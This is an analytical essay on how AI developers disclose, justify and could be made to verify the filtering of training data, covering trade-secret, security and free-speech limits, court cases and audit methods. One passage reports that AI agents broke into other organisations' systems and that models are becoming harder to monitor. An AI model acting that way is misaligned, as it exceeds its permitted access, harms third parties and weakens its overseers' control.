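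The readers of model documentation are more like Morgan Stanley's analysts than like people buying software online. Fine-tuners and researchers know what a classifier is, and a procurement officer has a duty to compare products. The comparison doesn't hold for town councils and small clinics, which may have no expert to read a model card. A study by Liang and colleagues offers some direct evidence of how readers respond to documentation. They wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads tended to rise moderately afterwards. People may have responded to the facts in the cards, or just been reassured by a well-kept page.

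Investors can also benefit from disclosures they never read. When a few professionals find bad news in an annual report and sell, the share price falls, and later buyers pay less. Users of AI models mostly don't benefit this way, because no comparable price reflects how a model's training data was filtered. If one hospital learns from a model card that the developer removed virology from the training data, the next hospital still pays the same for the model and may never hear about the gap. Some developers belong to listed companies such as Alphabet, but a sentence about filtering is very unlikely to affect the share price of a company that size.

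The results on share prices are therefore weak evidence about AI. They show that specific wording contains information somebody can use, but model users need another way to pass it on. Published reviews and the AI Accountability Lab's grades could pass on some of it, provided developers disclose facts worth reviewing.

AI users also get less feedback than investors do. The guessers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment became more sceptical once they saw how often an undisclosed number turned out to be low. A hospital whose chatbot gives a poor answer about a virus seldom learns whether filtering was the cause, so buyers like it could go on trusting vague statements for years.

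Hope and colleagues found that specific wording had a significant effect only for companies that reported no spending on research and development. The difference in effect between these companies and the rest was statistically significant for trading volume but not for share prices, so the finding is tentative. One plausible explanation is that research-intensive companies fill their reports with details their competitors already know. Companies that spent more on research, which usually have more to lose from revealing their plans, also wrote less specifically. Nearly every AI developer spends heavily on research, so a rule that only told them to be specific might produce the same uninformative details, which is a reason to name the facts they must disclose.

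Comparing versions is likely to be less reliable for model cards than for the annual reports in *Lazy Prices*. Investors may sue a company that leaves outdated wording in its annual report, so unchanged wording is some evidence that the business hasn't changed much. Developers face less pressure to update a model card, so customers can infer less from wording that stays the same. A developer could solve this by stating, for each new model, whether it has changed any filter since the last one.

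The evidence on comment letters applies more directly, because AI developers already copy each other's wording. If the European Commission asked OpenAI or xAI what "safety" means in the sentence their summaries share, and published the improved answer, other developers would have a better example to copy.

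## Trade secrets, security and free speech as limits on required detail

A developer required to explain what "safety" means in its filtering statement might have good reasons to resist. Competitors could copy its filter, and someone looking for dangerous knowledge could use the explanation to work out which removed data to put back. In the United States, the developer could also argue that the Constitution protects it from having to explain its views on what is harmful. The strength of each objection depends on the kind of detail required.

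### What a rival could learn

Stricter filtering of web text generally improved Dolma's small test models, so a company that had spent months finding its best filter settings would have a commercial reason to keep them secret. xAI made a similar argument when it sued California over AB 2013, the state's training-data law. *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the company called training datasets and their usage trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a later filing in which xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

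Some disclosures about filtering would help a rival much more than others. A rival could run the complete filtering code the day it received it, but would learn almost nothing from a threshold alone.

The share of text that a filter removes falls somewhere in between. Suppose a developer reports that it trained on exactly 11.5 trillion tokens after a harm filter removed 8% of the text. A rival could calculate that the collection started at 12.5 trillion tokens. The rival couldn't do this if the developer gave the size only as "over 10 trillion", as the European template allows. The 8% figure also wouldn't let anyone rebuild the filter, because many different filters would remove that share.

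The trade-secret objection to disclosing how much data a filter removed is stronger for quality filters than for harm filters. If a leading company revealed that it had discarded 97% of its web text as low quality, rivals would learn that such severe filtering works at that scale and could skip some expensive experiments. They would gain much less from learning that it had removed 3% as pornography. However, quality filters can reflect value choices too.

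The trade secret argument is weaker still when the developer borrowed the filter. The Shutterstock word list and the UT1 website blocklist are public, so a developer that uses one can't claim the list is a secret. It could claim only that its decision to use the list is secret, and a rival would learn little from that decision.

Some of the reluctance to disclose comes from fear of lawsuits rather than of rivals. In *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*, the law firm Mintz warns that disclosing copyrighted training material could alert the owners and weaken the developer's position in court. This is a real concern for lists of sources, but a copyright owner could do very little with a figure for how much text a toxicity filter removed. Mintz advises developers to keep detailed internal records and write separate public versions that protect their secrets, which suggests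 that describing a system without revealing those secrets is ordinary legal work.

The EU handles the problem by giving regulators and companies that build on a model more detail than the public gets. According to the AI Act's preamble, the public summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. Trade secret protection limits what those companies can learn about curation, and regulators must keep what they receive confidential.

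This is a sensible way to protect filtering code, but it doesn't justify leaving out the share of data that a harm filter removes, because disclosing that figure reveals very little about how the developer curates its data.

### xAI's trade-secret claim in court

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Part of its case rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property. It also held that a company that submits data knowing the law allows the government to publish it has no reasonable expectation of secrecy.

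On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in central California refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), but thought xAI had described its secrets too abstractly.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI did not allege that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap. The day after it sued, xAI also posted a summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. Its actual concern was that the state would demand more detail. A developer with an unusual filter could bring a stronger case by identifying the filter to the judge in confidence.

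Another ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, makes these claims harder to win. An Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report information about certain prescription drugs and lets the state publish even trade secrets if it considers publication in the public interest. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a divided panel overturned a decision that had favoured PhRMA, the manufacturers' trade association.

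FindLaw notes that the judges weighed factors such as the economic impact and whether companies could reasonably have expected secrecy. PhRMA (2026), petitioning the Supreme Court, complained that under the ruling drug makers can never claim that publishing their secrets is a taking. That is the losing side's reading. AI developers might fare better, because states have regulated medicines for generations, while nobody required developers to report on filtering when they built the 2022 models that AB 2013 covers. A law limited to future models would avoid much of this problem, because developers would know the rules before designing their filters.

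### When the government can require a company to speak

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under strict scrutiny, the toughest test American courts apply, the government must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for commercial speech, requires a rule to directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary.

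The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device, promising that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and concerned the terms of his services. Such a requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception and can't be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

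The advertisement in *Zauderer* was a half-truth, so requiring developers to correct a half-truth such as "we filtered harmful content" would fit the case well. However, most statements about filtering are uninformative rather than misleading, and courts disagree about whether *Zauderer* extends to disclosures required for purposes other than preventing deception.

The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The Court objected that the notice wasn't about the clinics' own services and that abortion is a controversial topic.

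Unlicensed clinics had to disclose that they were unlicensed, in as many as 13 languages. The Court found that burden unjustified too, because California had shown only a hypothetical need for the notice. But the Court wrote that it didn't question the legality of purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. The share of data a developer removes is information about its own product, unlike the notice about abortion.

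### Why California couldn't ask platforms to define hate speech

A case about social media concerns a practice closer to data filtering. California's AB 587 required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined six categories of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation. They also had to report how many items they flagged and removed in each category. Platforms faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

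A trial judge considered these reports factual because a platform only had to describe its existing policies and could decline to adopt any of the categories. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), holding that the category reports were not commercial speech and would probably fail strict scrutiny. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the objection that a platform would have to reveal its "policy opinion about contentious issues". Even a platform that reported having no definition of hate speech would reveal something about its views.

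The Ninth Circuit's order covered the numbers as well as the definitions, because AB 587 tied both to the same six categories. A court can therefore decline to treat a count as purely factual if the government chooses what companies must count. A rule requiring developers to report how much hate speech they removed would look much like AB 587, unlike a rule requiring them to report the share of documents each of their filters removed.

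The judges left open whether California could require platforms to describe how automated systems enforce their terms, or to list the languages in which those terms are unavailable. Neither requirement mentions a contentious category, and neither would a duty to report which languages a filter covers.

### What companies can be required to count

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The court let California require them to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The judges stressed that no company had to "assign moral significance to its emissions", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

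The court held that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment. One would make companies report emissions by suppliers, customers and others outside their control. The other, from the second law, would make them publish an assessment of climate-related financial risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges distinguished past emissions from "subjective, value-laden judgments" about a politically contested subject. The ruling was divided and preliminary, and further review is possible.

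The table applies these decisions to rules a state might write about filtering. The last column is a prediction, since no court has considered such rules.

| What developers would have to publish | Closest ruling | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The share of text that each filter removed | *Sanchez*, on a company's own emissions | Fact |
| The kind of tool used, such as a word list or a classifier | *Sanchez*, on a company's own emissions | Fact |
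| The share of removed pages that were about medicine | *Sanchez*, on a company's own emissions | Probably fact |
| The developer's definition of hate speech | *X Corp.* | Probably opinion |
| What a supplier removed before selling the data | *Sanchez*, on other companies' emissions | Doubtful |
| Why the developer considers a category harmful | *X Corp.* and *Sanchez*, on climate risks | Opinion |

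Error rates are harder to classify as fact or opinion. A developer can't count the harmless text it removed without deciding what is harmless, and a state that supplied the definition would be imposing its own view. The developer could instead check a sample of deleted pages against its existing labelling instructions. That would produce a factual measure of how often the filter removed pages that the instructions would have kept. But a developer with very broad instructions would report few errors, so a sexual-health service would often learn more from the medical share.

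A state would also have to choose its justification carefully. In *Sanchez*, California argued that emissions reports would prevent companies from misleading the public about their environmental records. The judges found too little evidence that companies routinely misled the public, but they accepted that investors lacked information. A filtering law would probably also be easier to defend as a remedy for missing information, because most current statements about filtering are uninformative rather than deceptive.

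WilmerHale notes that the judges also credited studies in which companies subject to mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. Nobody has comparable evidence that developers improve their filters when they have to publish removal rates.

### The appeal over AB 2013

xAI's case will show whether a court extends this reasoning to training data. In refusing to suspend the law, Judge Bernal treated the required summaries as probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI systems, and applied intermediate scrutiny. PPC Land reports that he rejected xAI's argument that no consumer could usefully evaluate a model from information about its training data. But he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, partly because neither side had yet produced much evidence on whether the law asks for more than it needs to.

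xAI appealed. Its opening brief describes the state's only interest as "consumer curiosity" and argues that this isn't enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). That criticism has some force against a duty to list the date a developer first used a dataset. It has much less against a duty to disclose a filter that deletes medical pages, because a health service would use that fact to decide what to test.

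California replied that the summaries are factual product disclosures that people can use to compare systems and work out where biases and limitations come from. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, supported the state. In its brief, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argued that courts should be more lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

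The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That is hard to answer under AB 2013 because its list of twelve topics isn't exhaustive. A short, closed list of filtering facts would set a clearer limit. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision and AB 2013 remained in force. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling for the company could endanger other AI transparency laws.

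### If filters express values, is describing them an opinion?

Critics who argue convincingly that filters embody value choices make it easier for developers to call any description of a filter an opinion. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts for its feeds as expressive, much like an editor's choices. A developer could argue that selecting training data is expressive too.

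That argument isn't enough to exempt developers from disclosing facts about their filtering. A newspaper's choice of stories is expressive, but the number of stories it printed is still a fact. If a developer reports that it deleted every page containing any word on a list, and that this removed 8% of documents, readers can see that it preferred losing harmless pages to keeping harmful ones. The developer doesn't have to defend that preference or even admit to having one.

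Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, would find this inadequate. Orr argues that knowing what a dataset contains gives little insight into why, and that the public can't contest decisions without knowing the reasons for them. This criticism is serious because developers' reasons would be the hardest information for American governments to compel. But customers and researchers can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, as long as they know its results. Dodge and colleagues, for example, recommended against blocklists after measuring what C4's word list had deleted.

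AB 2013 already requires developers to give the "intended purpose" of cleaning their data. A stated purpose is close to a reason, but a developer can answer "to reduce sexual content" without explaining why it considers sexual content harmful.

### A different balance in Europe

American courts almost automatically strike down laws that compel opinions, but European law has no equivalent rule. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but governments may restrict both if the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim. European judges would therefore consider how much a rule on disclosing filtering helps readers and how much it burdens developers, whether it requires developers to state facts or explain their reasons.

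The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms to publish counts of their moderation decisions by type of illegal content or rule broken, much as California's AB 587 did. X therefore has to do in Europe much of the reporting it persuaded a court to block in California. The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools, and to give users specific reasons when they remove a post.

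The EU could plausibly require similar figures for training filters, and even a short explanation of why a developer chose its filtering criteria. It hasn't done so, mainly because the AI Act gives so much weight to trade secrets. The European approach also has a drawback that American judges take seriously. If officials can demand reasons for deleting political text, a developer may choose whatever filter they will most readily accept.

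### What an attacker could learn

The security objection applies to filters for knowledge that could help someone cause serious physical or digital damage. A developer that deleted sex education or political opinions can't raise it, because disclosing those deletions wouldn't help anyone cause such damage.

For weapons and hacking, disclosing the broad category of filtered data reveals little. Someone seeking knowledge of biological weapons already knows what topic to look for, and anyone with access to the model can find gaps in its knowledge by asking it questions. Restoring that knowledge takes suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be harder to get than computing power.

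More detailed disclosures could help someone find the dangerous text that developers filtered out. A list of removed documents would point to it directly, and a blocklist of technical terms could serve as search terms. Releasing the classifier could be even riskier, because people could use it to find dangerous pages. Developers have good reason to keep all three private, even though researchers would find them useful.

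Disclosing very narrow filter categories carries a subtler risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), describes an "attention hazard", in which merely pointing to a potent idea increases the danger even if the underlying information is public. A developer that named the methods it feared most would be sharing an expert's judgement about which ones to pursue. Developers should also avoid disclosing a weapons filter's weaknesses, such as a language in which it works badly. The same information about a hate-speech filter would help a moderation firm far more than an attacker.

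People who want their text in the training data could also exploit disclosure. A propagandist who knows which words trigger deletion can avoid them. This risk is a reason to keep a private blocklist unpublished, but not to withhold the share of text it removed, since that figure would not help anyone evade the filter.

Developers have disclosed different amounts about such filters. O'Brien and colleagues published their blocklist's size, their thresholds and the shares removed, which don't reveal any dangerous terms. Anthropic, in its study of weapons-related text, and Moonshot withheld how much they removed. Security is a poor explanation for withholding that figure, because it would be almost useless to an attacker.

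WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, had to avoid giving readers instructions for causing harm. Its questions cover knowledge close to the most dangerous material, but those considered too sensitive were removed, and access to an accompanying collection of biology papers was restricted. A developer could likewise describe a filter publicly and share its sensitive parts only with people it has vetted.

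### A statement that meets all three objections

A hypothetical developer might publish this statement: "We used a private list of terms and a classifier to remove text relevant to biological weapons. This deleted 5% of documents in the last stage of pretraining. Of 1,000 deleted documents we sampled, 600 were ordinary medical or virology papers." A hospital could decide from this statement to test the model on virology and to supply its own papers.

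A rival couldn't rebuild the filter from this statement, so trade-secret law gives the developer little reason to withhold it. The developer could still keep its code, its classifier and the exact settings of its quality filters private. The security objection rules out publishing the terms and the deleted documents, but not the broad category or the numbers.

American free-speech law would probably let a state require developers to disclose the share of data removed and the kinds of tool used. It would probably also allow a requirement to count the medical papers removed, if the state can show that buyers need the figure. The state probably couldn't make the developer explain why it was worth losing 600 medical papers to remove the other 400 documents. But the First Amendment restricts only the government, so a hospital can still refuse to buy the model without that explanation.

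## How a filtering statement could be checked

A hospital that read the hypothetical statement about biological weapons couldn't tell whether the developer had deleted 5% of the documents, or whether 600 of the 1,000 it sampled were ordinary medical or virology papers. The developer could have made up both figures, even though their detail suggests careful measurement. A developer that wanted hospitals as customers would be tempted to report 100 such papers instead of 600.

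Honest developers can get the numbers wrong too. An engineer might report the figure from a trial run and then change the threshold, or the filter might crash and skip a tenth of the files. A precise but wrong figure can do more damage than a vague phrase like "filtered for safety", which buyers can see contains very little information. After reading "100 of 1,000", they may decide that they don't need to test the model on virology.

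### What outsiders could see

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts data transparency into two levels. At level 1 the developer describes its data in writing, and at level 2 it gives people some form of access to the data. The last column of the table applies these levels to filtering.

| Level | What the developer provides | What an outsider could confirm about a filter |
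|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the data, including cleaning and filtering | Only whether the description fits the developer's other documents |
| 1b. Supply chain information | An account of how and from whom it got the data | Very little, though the account may point to a supplier that filtered the data first |
| 2a. Membership access | Yes-or-no answers about whether a given document is in the data | Whether particular pages survived |
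| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or some samples | What kinds of text survived, if the sample is random |
| 2c. Full access | All the data from at least one part of the model's development | Everything that survived in that part |

AB 2013 and the European summaries mostly call for level 1 information, which Shen and colleagues consider extremely hard to verify from a finished model. They found no current policy that requires membership access.

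With membership access, a sexual-health service could take 500 pages about contraception and 500 about gardening from the same public crawl and check which ones the developer kept. If 60% of the contraception pages were missing and only 20% of the gardening pages, some step in the pipeline probably treated the two subjects differently. The service still wouldn't know whether a harm filter or a quality filter was responsible.

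Even full access covers only the text a model trained on, not the text the developer threw away. Somebody checking a filter also needs the deleted documents, or the original collection to compare with what is left. They would also have to trust that the developer had handed over everything, because a developer could disclose a carefully filtered dataset and hide an unfiltered one it also trained on. Shen and colleagues point out that it is much harder to show that a disclosed dataset is complete than to show that the developer used it, because a tester has to guess what might be missing.

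### Re-running the filter

If a developer names a public filter, such as the Shutterstock word list, anyone can download the Common Crawl release the developer used, apply the filter, and compare the share it removes with the published figure. They can also read the deleted pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters this way, and it is the best method for finding out what a public filter tends to remove.

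Rerunning a published filter on the raw crawl can't prove that the developer ran it. A different result also doesn't prove that the published figure is false, because the result depends on the order of the filtering steps. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, of which 500 are surplus copies, and 100 documents contain a word on the filter's list. If the word filter runs first, it removes 10% of the collection. If deduplication runs first and 80 of those 100 documents are surplus copies, the word filter removes 20 of the remaining 500, or 4%. A developer that published the 4% without mentioning the order would look dishonest to anyone who ran the word filter on the raw crawl and got 10%.

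This method is also useless for filters that developers have good reason to keep private, such as a list of terms related to nerve agents.

### Sampling what the filter kept and removed

An auditor with access to the developer's files could check a private filter under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would draw 1,000 documents at random from the deleted text and 1,000 from the kept text, mix them, and label each one without knowing which set it came from.

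Sampling can show a hospital roughly how much medical text a filter deleted, but it can't show a government that no recipe for a nerve agent got through. If 600 of 1,000 sampled deletions are medical papers, then medical papers probably make up between 57% and 63% of everything deleted. If the auditor finds nothing harmful in a sample of 1,000 kept documents, as many as 0.3% of all kept documents could still be harmful, at the usual 95% level of confidence. In a collection of one billion documents, that would be 3 million. To get the limit down to one in a million, the auditor would have to read about 3 million documents and find nothing harmful.

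The auditor has to draw the sample, since a developer could otherwise pick documents that made its filter look accurate. The developer also needs to have kept the deleted text, or be able to recreate it by rerunning the filter on the original collection. The labels may be unreliable too. Two careful people can agree fairly easily on whether a page is about medicine, but the two students in the 2026 audit often disagreed about which pages to remove.

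Word lists are easier to check. The auditor can search all of the kept text for the listed words, and if the developer claimed to have deleted every page containing one, the developer would have to explain even a single match. But a search can't show that a whole subject is gone. Shen and colleagues, discussing an American court's decision to let copyright owners inspect a developer's training data, similarly warn that an inspector who searches for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations.

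### Reading the code

Shen and colleagues suggest that regulators could inspect source code to confirm that a developer had processed its data to improve quality. An inspector could see that one listed word is enough to delete a page, or that educational pages skip the toxicity filter. An exemption like the one for Apertus would be hard to hide in code, though a developer could easily leave it out of a summary.

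Code reveals less when the filter is a classifier. It loads the model and compares its score with a threshold, but doesn't show which pages score highly. To find that out, the inspector would have to run the classifier or read a sample of what it deleted. The code also doesn't prove that the developer ran it or show which settings they used. Logs from the run would be better evidence, although a dishonest developer could edit them.

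Regulators would need people who can check filtering statements. Shen and colleagues think existing privacy and consumer agencies, which have few if any AI experts, likely can't investigate complaints about data disclosures.

### Testing the finished model

Most users can only test the model, and a poor score in virology doesn't prove that a filter removed the subject. Safety training may have lowered the score. The crawler may have missed the specialist journals, the developer may have left them out for copyright reasons, or the model may be too small to retain rare facts.

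Failing a virology test is weak evidence that a model's developer filtered virology out of its training data. Suppose, for illustration, that developers filtered virology out of the training data for 30 of every 100 models, and that 90% of those 30 fail the test. Suppose also that 40% of the other 70 fail for unrelated reasons. Then 27 filtered models and 28 unfiltered ones fail, so a model that fails has only a 49% chance of having been trained on filtered data.

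A tester could improve on this by looking only at models that do well on equally obscure biology, such as plant diseases. If only 10% of the unfiltered models in that group failed on virology, and the other figures stayed the same, the chance would rise to 79%. That would be a good reason to ask the developer, but well short of proof.

A model's knowledge of a subject doesn't prove that the developer lied about filtering it, either. Moonshot's model kept most of its hacking skill after the company removed security material from the later stages of training. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models reproduced passages they hadn't trained on, word for word, by combining fragments from other texts.

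A tester can get a clearer answer by planting text. Researchers insert unique strings, called "canaries", into data so that they can later detect whether a model trained on it. A tester could publish pages that a filter should remove, each containing a different random string, and later ask the model to complete the strings. If the model can complete any of them, at least one of the pages, or a copy, got through the filter. If it can't, the tester learns almost nothing, because models don't memorise all their training data.

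### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography might one day let a developer prove what it did without revealing its data. In one approach that Shen and colleagues describe, the developer commits to a dataset before training, for example by publishing a digital fingerprint of it. The developer then issues proofs that every training step used only data consistent with that commitment. In another, the developer runs its software inside a sealed area of a processor, and the processor certifies exactly what code ran there.

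If the second approach worked at scale, a developer could run a secret blocklist for biological weapons in the sealed area and publish a certified count of the documents it deleted. Outsiders could then trust the 5% figure without seeing any terms on the list, which re-running a public filter doesn't allow.

Shen and colleagues present these methods as directions for research, partly because cryptography is still slow at this scale. A more basic limit, they note, is that cryptographic methods depend on exact matches. Changing one word gives a document a completely different fingerprint, so a developer could prove that it had excluded a particular file but not that it had excluded every rewritten version. They suspect the methods may mainly suit information with a single exact form, such as the time of a training run.

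A proof that a filter ran would also not show whether the filter was good. A developer could prove that it applied a word list even if that list had wrongly deleted pages on contraception.

### The record of nutrition labels

Campaigners for data transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model. Shen and colleagues, drawing on work by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, report that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped using random samples to verify labels. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

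The 48% figure covers two vitamins, which can break down in storage, and it doesn't measure how far off the labels were or in which direction, so it doesn't show that half of food companies were lying. But the labels gave exact amounts in a standard format, which is more than any current rule requires for filters, and they were still often wrong.

Food is also far easier to check, because anyone can buy a carton of juice and send it to a laboratory. Competitors sometimes challenge each other's claims, as when the pomegranate juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice. A rival AI developer can buy access to a model but not to its training data, so regulators who relied on competitors to find false removal rates would probably wait a long time.

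Companies can also comply with a disclosure rule in ways that defeat its purpose. After American law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since a company risks less by over-reporting it than by missing it. A developer facing penalties for understating its deletions might similarly protect itself by reporting that every filter "may remove medical content", which would be useless to a hospital.

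### Penalties in California and Europe

AB 2013, which xAI is still trying to overturn, doesn't assign enforcement to any agency or mention auditing. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can win a court order or get money back but not collect penalties. A sexual-health service would have to show that it lost money because the developer hadn't described its filter, which would be hard without already knowing what the filter removed.

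The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and documents, get access to models for testing, and require a developer to fix problems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. A California court would have to count thousands of violations to reach even €15 million.

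The AI Act gives individuals no explicit right to sue, but the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on a model. An engineer who knew that a published removal rate was false could report it through the whistleblower tool, and might be the only person outside management able to expose it.

The Commission can fine a developer that never publishes a training summary, but it would have more trouble punishing one for a false removal rate on a model card, because the Act doesn't require developers to publish that figure. The Commission could get around this by sending a formal request for information. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) notes that companies can be fined for answering such a request with half-truths. A developer would therefore have to be more careful in a letter to the AI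 Office than on its model card.

### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week, which fits that date. Some later accounts give 1 September, the day the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing.

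In its August requests, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies, including some that hadn't published a training summary, how they comply with copyright rules. Earlier that month, the AI Accountability Lab had counted about 20 models that it thought were missing a summary.

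The reported October requests were a separate round, sent only to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected anyone in the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

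None of the reported questions is about what a developer filtered out of its training data. That is understandable in a year when AI agents were hacking other organisations, but it means nobody has yet tested whether the AI Office could get a useful answer about a filter, or check that answer. In November, several civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves, such as their computing power and test results. Inspectors who could check those would already have some of the skills needed to check a removal rate.

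## A proposed reporting standard and its weaknesses

Inspectors can check a removal rate only if the developer has stated one, and neither California nor the European Union requires developers to state it. Lawmakers who want more informative statements about filtering could choose among four designs.

### Four ways to make developers explain their filters

The simplest standard is an open duty to disclose any material fact about a filter. It would cover techniques that nobody has invented yet, whereas a form written for blocklists and classifiers might have no box for a filter that deletes single words. It would also adapt to what readers need. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, draw on decades of work in sustainability reporting to argue that companies should first decide whom a report is for, because investors, governments and researchers make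 different decisions. Under an open duty, a developer with many hospital customers would have to write more about medicine than one that sells to games studios.

But the developer would decide what is material, and readers can't tell when a fact they don't know about has been left out. They would also struggle to compare companies. California set no standard format for privacy disclosures, and Shen and colleagues cite a critic who called the results "functionally useless".

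With a fixed template, every developer answers the same questions, so readers can spot blanks and compare answers. How much this helps depends on the questions. Blankvoort and colleagues found the European summaries hard to grade consistently because the template invites narrative answers, which varied widely in form. Developers can also fill in a field without answering the question. In a document for its Phi-4 model that resembles the template, Microsoft responded to a question about whether it had trained on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Templates also become outdated. Maynard, a blogger who compared the summaries, notes that the three size bands no longer distinguish between large modern models.

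A third design would have developers release the filter's code along with labelled samples of what it kept and removed. Outsiders could then investigate questions the developer never considered. Google first released C4 as a script for rebuilding the dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023), and outside researchers later measured what its word list had deleted. But many interested people lack the computing power to rebuild a dataset, and a town council couldn't do much with a script. Releasing the code for a filter that removes weapons information could also help attackers.

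The last design would drop disclosure and require developers to test the finished model. A sexual-health service wants good answers about contraception and cares about word lists only if they affect those answers. Shen and colleagues point out that developers can correct for unbalanced data later in training, so representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Tests also catch gaps from any cause, reveal no trade secrets, and can be repeated by anyone with access to the model. If there were a good public test for every subject that mattered to somebody, most disclosure about filters would be unnecessary.

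Tests don't exist for every gap that filtering leaves, and whoever writes them has to guess where the gaps are. Few people would have thought to check whether a filter for sexual and violent pictures had made an image generator produce fewer pictures of women. Users also can't tell from a poor score what caused it.

A template is the best starting point because blank fields show what a developer has not disclosed. The other designs can cover its weaknesses. The template can include a field for test results and end with an open question about any other material fact, and developers can give auditors the code and samples.

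### What earlier proposals contribute

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), proposed the best-known template for describing data. It is modeled on the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty questions in a datasheet, on subjects from a dataset's motivation to its maintenance. Filtering falls under preprocessing, which is only one of those subjects.

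Data statements, designed for language data, come closer to addressing value choices. Their categories include the reasons for selecting the text, the varieties of language in it and the demographics of the people who labelled it, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training DataBrief*.

Completing such documents takes time. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* produced datasheets for three popular datasets, concluded that the method wouldn't scale with limited resources, and switched to a shorter format called data briefs. Large developers had the resources for the work, but some stopped doing it. Hugging Face describes how Google's disclosure shrank from the reproducible C4 dataset in 2019 to datasheets for several models in 2021 and 2022, and then to a single sentence about PaLM 2's data in 2023.

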